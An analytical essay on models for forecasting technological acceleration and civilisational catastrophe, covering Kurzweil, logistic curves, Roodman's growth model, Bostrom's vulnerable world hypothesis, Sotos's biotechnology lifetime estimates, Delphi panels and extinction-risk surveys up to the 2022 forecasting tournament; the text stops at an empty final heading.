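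Kurzweil's claim that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000 assumes that the rate doubles every decade. Counting each decade at its final rate gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. Letting the rate rise smoothly gives about 14,800. Either number requires a unit of progress that applies equally to computers, medicine and transport, and no such unit exists. Computing per dollar is measurable, but it is only one of the things his law of accelerating returns is supposed to cover.

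Kurzweil dates the "singularity", a profound transformation of human abilities by machine intelligence, to 2045. He chose the year when, on his curve, new computing added that year would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains in 2005, not a year when the curve reaches infinity. The same curve has machines roughly equalling all those brains in the early 2030s, but he did not consider that transformative enough. The date therefore moves by more than a decade depending on which multiple of human brain capacity is used as the threshold. Assessors have scored his shorter-range predictions very differently, partly because many of them are also loosely defined.

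The standard objection is that single technologies follow S-shaped curves, growing quickly at first and then levelling off at a ceiling. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate is

r(1 − y/L)

where y is the present level, L is the ceiling and r is the initial growth rate. At 5% of the ceiling, growth is still 95% as fast as it was at the start. Early data therefore look almost exactly exponential whether the ceiling is near or far away.

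Kurzweil accepts that each technology levels off, but argues that as it does, the pressure to find a replacement grows and a new S-curve begins. Computing has passed through five such stages, from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to integrated circuits, while the combined curve kept rising. This is a good answer to predictions that progress in computing must stop when chips reach their limits, but it is weaker as a general law. Airliners became much faster until jets arrived in the 1950s, and ordinary services have flown at about the same speed since. Supersonic airliners were the next S-curve, but too few passengers would pay for them. Kurzweil would say that the law concerns information technologies, which excludes airliners but also limits the law to part of history.

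Critics have used S-curves to fix dates as well. In 2002 the physicist Theodore Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to lists of major milestones since the Big Bang. He preferred the logistic, which implied that the rate of change had already peaked and would now decline. The same milestones can therefore be used to predict either an approaching singularity or a slowdown. The lists are also biased, because people remember more of the recent past and so find turning points closer together there. Kurzweil tried to answer this objection by combining 15 lists, but all of them were compiled from roughly the same point in history, so they could share the same bias.

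Past population forecasts are a reason to distrust the ceiling of a fitted logistic curve. In the early twentieth century, the biologist Raymond Pearl and others fitted logistic curves to human numbers and predicted a series of limits. The population passed each one without pausing, according to *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*. Von Foerster and colleagues erred in the other direction, expecting no levelling-off in time.

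### Roodman's model of world output

David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built a more careful version of the population argument in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He used world economic output since 10,000 BCE. Leaving out the random part, output Y in his model changes at the rate

dY/dt = sY^(1+B) + δY

where s is the strength of the feedback from output to growth, δ adds steady growth or decay, and B decides whether the feedback gets stronger as the economy grows. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If it is above zero, output can reach infinity in a finite time. The 1960 equation has the same form, with B close to 1 and δ equal to zero. Roodman estimated B from the data, so the model could have found ordinary exponential growth. It found explosive growth instead.

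The main advance in Roodman's model is how it handles chance. Von Foerster and colleagues treated each departure from the curve as an error that had no effect on later years. In Roodman's model, a plague or a lucky invention changes the level from which the economy then grows, much like the permanent shocks in Farmer and Lafond's model of costs. Each simulated history therefore has its own date of infinite output, and the median is 2047.

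Roodman does not expect infinite output, which is physically impossible. He points out that the model leaves out natural resources, and that if growth can use them up, an explosion may turn into a collapse. But he argues against dismissing the result, because a model that describes the past well and leads to an impossible future suggests to him that the world economy is not naturally stable, and that steady growth may not be the safe default economists often assume.

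The historical data behind these models are poor. For most of the 12,000 years, researchers estimate output by multiplying a rough population figure by an assumed income near subsistence, so the early output figures mostly reflect population estimates. Recent growth does not fit well either. On a simple curve, the growth rate doubles each time the years left before the explosion halve, so it should double between 2007 and 2027. World output instead grew by around 5% a year in the 1950s and 1960s and has averaged a little over 3% since the mid-1970s. Adding random shocks lets the model accommodate slow decades by moving the explosion later. This is realistic, but it also means that a few slow decades can hardly refute the model.

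*1960* (Alexander, 2019) attributes the slowdown to a change in population growth. Larger populations used to produce more inventors, whose inventions supported still larger populations. When richer families began having fewer children, extra wealth stopped producing extra researchers, and the singularity was "cancelled". AI might restore the loop if money could buy machine researchers directly. This is plausible, but the historical curve provides no evidence that it will work, because the 12,000 years of data include no case of machines replacing researchers.

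### Growth and destructive power

A law that predicts infinite growth by a certain date must fail before that date, since no real population or economy can become infinite. A reader in 1960 could have been sure that the pattern von Foerster and colleagues had found would end by 2026, and it ended more than half a century before then. The equation could not show whether famine, war or smaller families would end it, and its close fit to two millennia of data did not indicate that the end was only a few years away.

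None of these laws contains a term for destructive power. The population equation is smooth through 1945, although the first atomic bomb changed what a state could do to its enemies. Adams thought that radium marked a change of phase, but his dates would have been the same if it had released no energy. Economic growth makes it easier to pay for weapons, but nuclear arsenals shrank between 1986 and 2023 while world output roughly tripled. Even a perfect forecast of output in 2047 would therefore not be enough to predict what people could destroy by then. We would also need an estimate of how often new inventions turn out to be highly destructive.

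## Models of how long until a civilisation-destroying invention

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put balls back, so if the urn contains a black ball and they keep drawing, they will eventually draw it. A forecaster can turn this picture into a waiting time by estimating either how often ruinous inventions appear or how many people could misuse one.

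### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. When Szilard thought of the chain reaction, nobody knew that a bomb would need materials that are hard to produce. In Bostrom's scenario, anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. A government could not have removed glass and metal from the world, or kept the method secret for long, because scientists elsewhere would have rediscovered it. Some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom, or to see what would happen. Bostrom concludes that humanity avoided this through luck rather than wise policy.

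His argument has three premises:

1. Technological development continues.
2. At some point it produces capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely" under present conditions.
3. Those conditions persist. States still cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world still has no dependable way to solve disputes over vital security interests, and people still have a wide range of motives. A few of them would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, a group Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual".

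If all three premises are true, devastation is extremely likely. The hypothesis is only the second premise. It does not imply that humanity is doomed, because people could in principle make one of the other two false.

"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in world output that lasts longer than a decade. The first would now be about 1.2 billion deaths, leaving roughly seven billion survivors, and the second need not involve any deaths, so it is a mistake to cite the hypothesis as a forecast of human extinction. Bostrom defines a separate version for existential catastrophe, but most of his paper concerns the lower threshold. He regards even the lower version as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

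A black ball could be a weapon that anyone can use, a technology that gives states a strong reason to strike first, or one that tempts millions of people into small harmful acts that add up to a disaster. It could also cause a disaster by accident. Before an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. Bostrom says it was lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the earlier one about igniting the atmosphere.

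### The completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gives a reason to think that if a ruinous technology is possible, people will eventually develop it. His "technological completion conjecture" is that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide. Governments and companies may neglect a capability for decades, but general knowledge and tools keep improving until even a tiny effort is enough to develop it.

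Bostrom points out that the conjecture could be false in two ways. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach however long people tried, or it might be within reach but never attract the effort. Herman Kahn's doomsday machine and Edward Teller's 10,000-megaton bomb are examples of the second so far, though sixty or seventy years is a short time to test a claim about the indefinite future.

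The conjecture gives no dates and no evidence that a black ball is physically possible. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not mean using it. The conjecture applies equally to protective technologies, so if it is true, people will eventually have every possible defence as well.

### Putting numbers on the urn

Suppose that one major invention in 1,000 is ruinous and that five major inventions appear each year. These figures are made up. A century then brings 500 major inventions, and applying the compounding formula to inventions instead of years gives a chance of 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%, that at least one is ruinous.

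| Share of inventions that are ruinous | Chance within a century | Time until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 14 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 39% | 139 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | about 1,400 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | about 14,000 years |

The answer ranges from near certainty to near impossibility, and the urn model gives no reason to prefer one row over another. The number of draws is also arbitrary, because there is no agreed way to count major inventions. A forecaster who counted 50 lesser inventions a year and thought one in 10,000 was ruinous would again get 39%, because the result depends only on the product of the two numbers. In both cases, that product is an average of one ruinous invention every 200 years.

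The Vulnerable World Hypothesis would be true even if Bostrom's urn of possible inventions held only one black ball and people took thousands of years to draw it. If 100,000 balls remain, one is black, and people draw 500 each century in random order, the chance of drawing the black ball in the next century is 0.5%, and the average wait is about 10,000 years.

### Why past survival is weak evidence

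History might seem to show what share of major inventions would destroy civilisation. At five a year, people have made about 1,250 in the past 250 years without destroying themselves. The chance of surviving them all would be about 3.5 in a million if one in 100 were ruinous, and 29% if one in 1,000 were. This appears to rule out the top row of the table but not the others.

Anyone who counts the draws will find no fatal inventions, whether the share of fatal ones is one in 100 or one in a million, because an invention that killed everyone would have left nobody to count. This is an observer selection effect. Von Hoerner (1973), in *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication*, noticed the same bias in estimates of how many stars have planets, since people can ask the question only if they live on a planet.

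Philosophers disagree about how much the effect weakens the evidence from survival. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but would still be right to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival is some evidence that inventions are rarely ruinous. Critics of the comparison reply that the prisoner existed before the shots, whereas people alive today would never have been born if an earlier invention had ended the species.

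The dispute matters much less at Bostrom's threshold, because a disaster that killed 15% of humanity would leave plenty of people to record it. No invention has yet caused one, which is evidence that such inventions are rare, and 1,250 draws without a devastation would make it unlikely that more than about one in 400 inventions is devastating. Smaller societies provide further evidence, because outsiders survive to describe their fate. Bostrom knows of no human civilisation that its own inventions clearly destroyed, though he mentions Easter Island as a possible local case, since its people may have ruined their environment by cutting down the forest.

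But all of this evidence is relevant only to the extent that future inventions resemble past ones. Almost nothing invented before 1945 could have killed 15% of humanity, so most of the 1,250 draws are weak evidence about an urn that now includes engineered organisms.

### Lifetimes of civilisations on other planets

Astronomers have approached the same problem through the Drake equation, which Frank Drake devised in 1961 to estimate how many civilisations in our galaxy are sending signals. In its shortest form, the equation multiplies the rate at which such civilisations appear by L, their average lifetime.

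Sebastian von Hoerner, a German astronomer, published one of the first detailed estimates of L in *Science* in 1961. He gave a 5% chance that a technical civilisation would end by destroying all life on its planet, after about 100 years, and a 60% chance that it would destroy only the higher forms of life, after about 30 years. He assigned 15% to degeneration after 30,000 years and 20% to a loss of interest in technology after 10,000 years. Nearly two-thirds of these civilisations destroy themselves within about a century, but the rest last long enough to raise the average to about 6,500 years. A long L is therefore compatible with a very dangerous first century.

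None of these inputs came from observation. In his 1973 article von Hoerner used a lifetime of 100,000 years, about fifteen times his earlier average, and called it "just a free guess". *The Drake Equation as a Function of Spectral Type and Time* (2017) gives Drake's figure as 10,000 years and adds that much of the early speculation reflected the fear of nuclear war. *The Drake Equation at 60* (2021) lists von Hoerner among the early researchers who felt that as many as 99% of civilisations would destroy themselves before making contact, compared with 65% in his 1961 estimate.

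The lack of any detected signal from other civilisations might be some evidence of how long they last. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, argue that if intelligent life is common, its technical civilisations must last no more than about 5,000 years on average, or we would have found one. Universe Today's *How Long Do Civilisations Last* quotes their warning that this is an upper bound and not a prediction. If intelligent life is very rare, however, the lack of signals is compatible with any lifetime. Carl Sagan made a similar point in 1978, when he called despair about self-destroying civilisations "quite premature" (quoted in Nielsen 2023).

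### When more people can do it

The second kind of model starts from the falling skill and money needed to do great harm. Let n be the number of people or groups able to destroy civilisation, and q the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently, the yearly hazard is

1 − (1 − q)^n

As equipment gets cheaper and techniques get easier, n rises, and the hazard rises with it even if people become no more malicious.

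Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At one in a million, the world would contain about 8,000 such people, but a random group of 180,000 specialists would probably contain none. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether only specialists have the capability. It also depends on how much harm each use does. If a small team needed a year to make one modest nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions, one success would be enough to destroy civilisation.

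Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, worked out this model in detail. Sotos, a physician, assumed that n and q stay constant and that civilisation ends the first time anyone acts. The chance of lasting y years is then (1 − q)^(ny), and the time by which half of all such civilisations have ended is approximately

0.7 / (nq)

For today's world he set n at about 2, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. To estimate how far biotechnology might raise it, he counted the authors of scientific articles indexed under "genetic techniques" from 2008 to 2015. He found 1,555,661 names, of which about 180,000 appeared on at least five articles. These are the people he thought might be able to exploit a dangerous technique if someone discovered one. He had no data for q and tried several values. Applying his formula to three values of n gives these median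 lifetimes in years:

| Yearly chance per person, q | 10,000 people | 180,000 people | 1.56 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 690 | 39 | 4.5 |
| 1 in 100 million | 6,900 | 390 | 45 |
| 1 in a billion | 69,000 | 3,900 | 450 |

Sotos concluded that the median survival time of a civilisation is decades to centuries, even with optimistic assumptions about human behaviour. The median is shorter if the number of people able to destroy civilisation grows. If 10,000 people could do so now, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of doing it in any year, the median would be 690 years if their number stayed constant, but about 135 years if it grew by 2% a year.

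These dates mark when a civilisation can no longer communicate with other stars, which is how Sotos defines its end. That might happen without extinction, for example if an attack wrecked its infrastructure, though he notes that the same formula would work for extinction. An earlier model by Joshua Cooper, which Sotos describes, counted deaths. Cooper gave each of ten billion people a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million of releasing an agent that kills about half the population, and found that it took an average of 8,000 years before fewer than 4,000 people remained. Those inputs imply about 1,000 attacks in the first year, so civilisation in any ordinary sense would end almost immediately. Most of the 8,000 years must pass after the population has become so small that attackers are rare.

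Counting authors is a crude way to estimate n, because some people publish under more than one name and many authors never do the laboratory work. Sotos accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms. The dangerous technique is also hypothetical, so the table describes what would follow if it existed, not how long we have from now.

Sotos also argues that letting q vary around its average could only shorten the lifetimes. This is true if some people are more dangerous than others, since one person certain to act is enough to end civilisation, but not if everyone shares the same uncertain value of q. Suppose a million people have the capability and q is equally likely to be 1 in 10 million or 1 in a billion. The chance of surviving a century is about 45%, because civilisation would probably survive if the lower value is correct. Putting the average value into the formula gives less than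 1%.

### Linked discoveries

Both models treat events as independent, but inventions are not. Bostrom suggests that elastic bands connect some balls, so that drawing one pulls out others. Such links can lower the risk for a given share of black balls. If one invention in 1,000 is ruinous but these inventions arrive in groups of ten, a century of 500 draws has about a 5% chance of producing a group, compared with a 39% chance of producing at least one ruinous invention if they are scattered. The other nine inventions in a group don't add to the risk, because one is enough to destroy a civilisation.

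The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues against treating invention as random, because engineers build each technology in steps from existing ones. His paper *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes mapping which technologies lead to which others, so that people can identify civilisation-destroying inventions in advance and avoid making them. He compares this to a mechanic who can repair a car without knowing every part, by understanding how groups of parts work together.

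Szilard's foresight about the chain reaction gives this idea some support, though he only partly succeeded in persuading other physicists to keep their results secret. Ćirković concedes that a technology nobody has predicted probably has only weak and indirect links to present knowledge, which are the hardest to map. A good map would also show malicious people where to look. If the completion conjecture is right, leaving a ball in the urn only delays when it is drawn, unless everyone leaves it there for as long as research continues.

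Ćirković also thinks that governments could shrink the apocalyptic residual, partly by resisting totalitarian movements, which he believes radicalise many would-be destroyers. In Sotos's formula, halving q doubles the median lifetime. Bostrom expects much less benefit. He estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk from widely available weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker or many thousands. When the number needed could lie anywhere across several powers of ten, halving the number available would seldom leave too few. Sotos addresses a different question, since he assumes that one attacker is always enough and asks how long it will be before someone acts.

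### Defences and the order of discovery

The most serious objection to the claim that disaster must come eventually is that people also invent defences. A constant yearly hazard of 0.5%, the rate in the urn example, makes disaster practically certain over several thousand years. But if better defences halved the hazard every 50 years, the total chance of disaster over all future time would be only about 30%. Even a hazard that never reaches zero therefore makes disaster inevitable only if it does not fall too quickly.

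Sotos defines n as the number of people who could succeed despite existing defences, so a good enough defence would reduce it to zero. He doubts that n could stay there. If biology allows a million attacks and each takes a year of work to counter, people could remain exposed for a million years. Besides inventing a remedy, someone must detect the attack, manufacture perhaps billions of doses and persuade governments to act in time. These are good reasons to expect delays, but they assume that each defence works against only one attack. Cleaner indoor air or better protective equipment would help against many diseases at once, including unknown ones.

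Timing can matter even if people are bound to invent everything. If a weapon creates a hazard of 1% a year until a defence arrives, the cumulative risk is 26% over a 30-year gap and 5% over a five-year gap. If the defence comes first, there may be no risk. Bostrom therefore recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. He concedes that this cannot solve the problem if attack keeps its advantage over defence even when both technologies are fully mature. Nobody knows whether attack would keep that advantage in biology.

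### Skill that is hard to pass on

Knowing how a weapon works is not enough to make one. The basic designs of nuclear weapons have been public for decades, yet Sotos puts n at about 2, because he counts only those who can obtain such weapons and deliver enough of them to end civilisation. Much of the missing ability is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by working alongside experts and cannot fully write down. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who had interviewed American weapon designers, argued that if such people retired without training successors, nuclear weapons could in a sense be uninvented. Their argument contradicts Bostrom's rule that balls never go back into the urn. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone.

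The need for tacit knowledge is more likely to delay the danger than to prevent it permanently. Later researchers can relearn a lost skill, usually faster than the pioneers learned it because they know it can be done. Engineers can also build a skill into equipment that other people buy, and falling prices, such as those for synthetic DNA, then spread it further. Medicine might also train many people for good reasons. Sotos imagines 200,000 hospitals employing perhaps a million staff who engineer viruses to treat cancer patients. In that world, keeping the ten-year risk to 1% would require q below one in a billion, which he thinks may be impossible given human nature.

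### The number nobody has measured

Nobody could establish such a low value of q by observation. Being 95% confident that it is below one in a billion would require about three billion person-years without an attack, or nearly 17,000 years of watching 180,000 specialists. The urn model has the same problem. Showing that fewer than one invention in 10,000 is ruinous would take about 30,000 harmless draws, or 6,000 years at five a year, and the result would apply only if later inventions were no more dangerous than earlier ones.

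Smaller crimes provide only indirect evidence. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters, so specialists do sometimes misuse their skills, but that case does not show how many would try to kill everyone. Both models therefore need an assumed value, either the share of ruinous inventions or q, before they can give a waiting time. Changing either value tenfold changes the median wait about tenfold.

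## Surveys, Delphi panels and forecasting tournaments

Expert elicitation means using a set procedure to collect specialists' estimates of a number that nobody has measured. Most published odds of human extinction come from some form of it. The results depend on who answers, how the organisers word the questions, and whether participants see one another's answers.

### RAND's 1964 Delphi study

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used the Delphi method to collect forecasts from 82 people. About half worked for RAND or advised it, and the others included the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. In the Delphi method, experts answer several rounds of questions anonymously and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. RAND had developed it as an alternative to meetings, where, as Gordon (2016) recalls in *The Delphi Method*, the loudest person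 may win and people hesitate to abandon an opinion in front of their colleagues.

Separate panels considered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each received four questionnaires, about two months apart. Members of the science panel first listed inventions they thought the world urgently needed and could have within 50 years. In the second round, they estimated the chance that each of 49 items would arrive in each of several periods. From these answers, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each person thought an item had a 50% chance of existing, then took the median. In the third round, Gordon and Helmer told the panel of any rough agreement and asked dissenters for their reasons. In the fourth, they shared those reasons with the panel and asked for dates again.

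The ranges below leave out the earliest 25% and the latest 25% of the answers. Dates without a range come from Gordon and Helmer's summaries of the world in 1984 and 2000.

| Development | Forecast date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic translating machines | By 1984 | In common use from the late 1990s |
| Machine that scores above 150 on a standard IQ test | 1990 (1984–2000) | Mid-2020s |
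| Fusion power | 1986 (1980–2000) | No power station yet |
| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 (1987–2000) | Not achieved |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 (1983–2000) | Not achieved |
| Effective ground-launched defence against long-range missiles | By 1984 | Limited systems only |
| Defence against such missiles by energy beams | By 2000 | Not achieved |
| Military force on the Moon | Never (1999–never) | None |

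The weapons panel suggested 58 systems, and Gordon and Helmer kept 32 after most members judged the rest unworkable or ineffective. None of the 32 was meant to kill everyone, although Herman Kahn had published his idea of a doomsday machine four years earlier. The closest were lethal biological agents, which came tenth in order of expected date. The panel expected half of the 32 systems within about ten years, which put biological agents in the mid-1970s at the latest. The United States already had some, and it renounced them in 1969. Gordon and Helmer had warned that secrecy would handicap the panel, because members who knew about current work could not discuss it and the others could only guess.

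Gordon and Helmer listed general immunisation, which the science panel had dated, as a possible defence against biological attack. The two panels' dates implied a gap of about twenty years or more between the weapon and a general defence, but the gap has now lasted more than sixty years.

Gordon and Helmer also asked the weapons panel for one set of dates assuming work continued at its current pace and another assuming a government started a crash programme. For more than half of the weapons, the panel expected a crash programme to at least halve the wait. When members had to give a single date, and so guess whether any government would start a crash programme, their answers varied more. The forecast, like that for the size of bombs, depended partly on what governments would want.

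### How well the panels did

Gordon later listed the study's hits and misses. The hits include oral contraceptives, organ transplants, automated translation and central data banks, and the misses include fusion power, weather control and a crewed landing on Mars. This scoring is generous because it mostly ignores the dates and counts oral contraceptives, which American doctors had been able to prescribe since 1960.

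Some forecasts were too conservative rather than too optimistic. Gordon and Helmer listed electronic delivery of newspapers to the home as conceivable by 2100, and newspapers were on the web by the mid-1990s. The population panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, when there were about 6.2 billion. Continuing the growth rate of the time, roughly 2% a year, would have given about 6.4 billion, so the experts did worse than a simple trend. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, notes that the panel expected 8 billion by 2100, a total the world had almost reached by 2020.

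Other Delphi studies disappointed their participants. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) describes a follow-up with contributors to a 1969 forecast. They found that their predictions had been too optimistic, and many had lost faith in the whole project.

### What agreement is worth

The Delphi method is supposed to bring opinions closer together, and it did in Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study. When they repeated a question, the range containing the middle half of the answers typically shrank to five-eighths of its original width. Some of this narrowing may reflect changes in who answered, since on five of the six panels no more than about a fifth of the members completed all four rounds.

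Wording also had a large effect. The science panel's median date for the widespread use of personality-changing drugs moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983 as Gordon and Helmer clarified the question and shared members' reasons. The IQ question was originally about machines becoming the most significant intelligence on Earth, and at least a quarter of the automation panel answered "never". When the question was instead about a test score, three-quarters gave a date of 2000 or earlier.

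The middle half of the answers spanned about as many years as there were until the median date. For a median date 36 years away, it ran on average from 24 to 60 years away. By the same rule, the range for a development expected in a century would run from 67 to 167 years away. But this range measures only how much the experts disagreed. For fusion, weather control and immunisation, it ended in 2000, and none of those forecasts had come true by 2026.

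The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) also reports a concern that pressure for consensus may suppress valuable information. Gordon and Helmer partly accepted that their own study had this problem, saying they should have pressed dissenters harder for their reasons. Anonymous feedback still seems better than a meeting, because in RAND's experiments later in the 1960s it usually made a group's estimates more accurate, while face-to-face discussion usually made them less accurate.

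### Odds for the next century and beyond

The 1964 war panel's median estimate was a 10% chance of another major war within ten years and about a 20% chance within 25. The panel did not estimate the chance that such a war would cause human extinction. Later writers estimated the probability of extinction, often by much less formal methods.

In *The End of the World* (1996), the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction within five centuries at 30%. The figure is one person's judgement, reached after reviewing threats from nuclear war to physics experiments. Leslie also took account of the "doomsday argument", according to which it would be surprising to find ourselves among the earliest people if humanity had a vast future. The book does not include a calculation of the 30% from measured quantities.

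In *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom asked people at a conference in Oxford for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The table gives the medians.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
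| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

For AI, the median was the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, so respondents seem to have thought that an AI disaster of that size would probably kill everyone. For nuclear war, the median for extinction was a tenth of that for a billion deaths. Nanotechnology weapons tied with AI as the most likely cause of extinction, eight years after Bill Joy's warning in *Wired*. Fourteen years after the survey, the organisers of the largest tournament on these risks did not ask about nanotechnology separately.

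Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey informal and advised treating its results with caution. They left out blank answers, which could have raised the medians if some of them meant zero. The respondents were attending a conference on global catastrophe, so they were probably more worried about it than other experts.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe, a broader category than extinction, at 1 in 6 within a century. He gave 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. These are also personal judgements, though Ord explains some of his reasoning. For AI, he started from about an even chance that machines would outperform people at almost every task within the century, so his 1 in 10 implies roughly a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if they do. He warned that each figure could easily be three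 times too high or too low. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he judged that the risk had fallen for climate change and risen for nuclear war, but he did not replace the overall 1 in 6.

### Judging the methods

According to Tonn and Stiefel (2013), no estimate of extinction risk existing at the time rested on a rigorous method suited to the problem. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) later systematically compared the methods behind such estimates, drawing on 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They judged the methods by their rigour, their handling of uncertainty, how easily researchers with little money could use them, and how useful the results were for communication and policy.

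They found no single best method. They were more critical of how often people who study existential risk cite numbers from poor applications of a method when better ones exist. A figure from a rough survey can therefore become standard just because others repeat it. Its meaning can also change as it is repeated. Rees gave even odds for the survival of civilisation, and some summaries turned these into odds of human extinction.

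Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, replied that a probability means little without the severity of the event. For example, the 2008 survey's medians for nuclear war were 30% for a million deaths and 1% for extinction, so an estimate of the chance of nuclear war is useful here only with an estimate of the chance that such a war would kill everyone. Baum also argued that better analyses would need large investments. In a comment on the forum post *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, Beard and colleagues accepted a trade-off between rigour and ease of use, but thought that the field could easily improve on both. That seems right in at least one respect, since stating whether a figure refers to extinction or to something broader takes little effort.

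### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy on questions that usually resolve within about two years. They answered 172 forecasting questions, from the price of hydrogen in 2024 to human extinction by 2100.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and later mixed teams. In the last stage, each mixed team could read another's forecasts and arguments. Participants could revise their answers throughout.

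The organisers rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve soon. For distant questions, they offered bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other participants' forecasts well. This was a version of the reciprocal scoring that Karger and his co-authors had proposed. These incentives created favourable conditions for testing whether good arguments could settle the dispute.

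Experts and superforecasters stayed far apart in their estimates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe (at least 10% of humanity dead) by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

The estimates in this section become easier to compare after conversion to a rate per century, assuming a constant risk.

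| Estimate | As published | Per century | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | 30% in 500 years | 7% | Extinction |
| Oxford survey, 2008 | 19% by 2100 | 20% | Extinction |
| Ord, 2020 | 1 in 6 in 100 years | 17% | Existential catastrophe |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 6% by 2100 | 8% | Extinction |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 1% by 2100 | 1.3% | Extinction |

Participants also named the year in which they expected humanity to die out. The median was the year 6261 for experts and 15,000 for superforecasters. If the risk were constant over time, the experts' median date would imply only about a 1.3% chance of extinction by 2100, but they said 6%, so they evidently thought this century unusually dangerous. The superforecasters' answers suggest the same, though less strongly.

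The groups disagreed most about AI. AI experts gave it a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave it 0.38%. The superforecasters' estimate was low partly because of when they expected advanced AI to arrive. They more than quadrupled it when told to assume that human-level or economically transformative AI would exist by 2070. But even five times their original estimate would be 1.9%, which is still below the experts' 3%.

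The superforecasters and Ord disagreed even more about engineered pathogens. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen at about 0.01%, while Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe at 3.3%. They also thought nuclear war was seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, whereas Ord thought engineered pandemics were over thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war. The difference between extinction and existential catastrophe is very unlikely to explain why they ranked the two risks in opposite order.

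### Who answered, and in what form

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Eight of the 14 specialists in biological risk were graduate students. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. One reader, commenting on the announcement, suggested that experts willing to spend months arguing about the end of the world might be unusually open to unorthodox ideas. If so, personality could explain part of the gap between the groups.

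The format of the answer may matter even more. In a related survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. People given a percentage scale may anchor on the numbers from 1 to 99 and treat 1% as the smallest serious answer. But the odds version also included examples of very unlikely events, which may have lowered the estimates.

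An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, because most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller could change an estimate a thousandfold. Surveys of AI researchers face the same difficulty. Tiny probabilities are hard to judge in any format, because few people have practised telling 0.01% from 0.1% and no one gets feedback on whether they chose correctly.

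### Why so few people changed their minds

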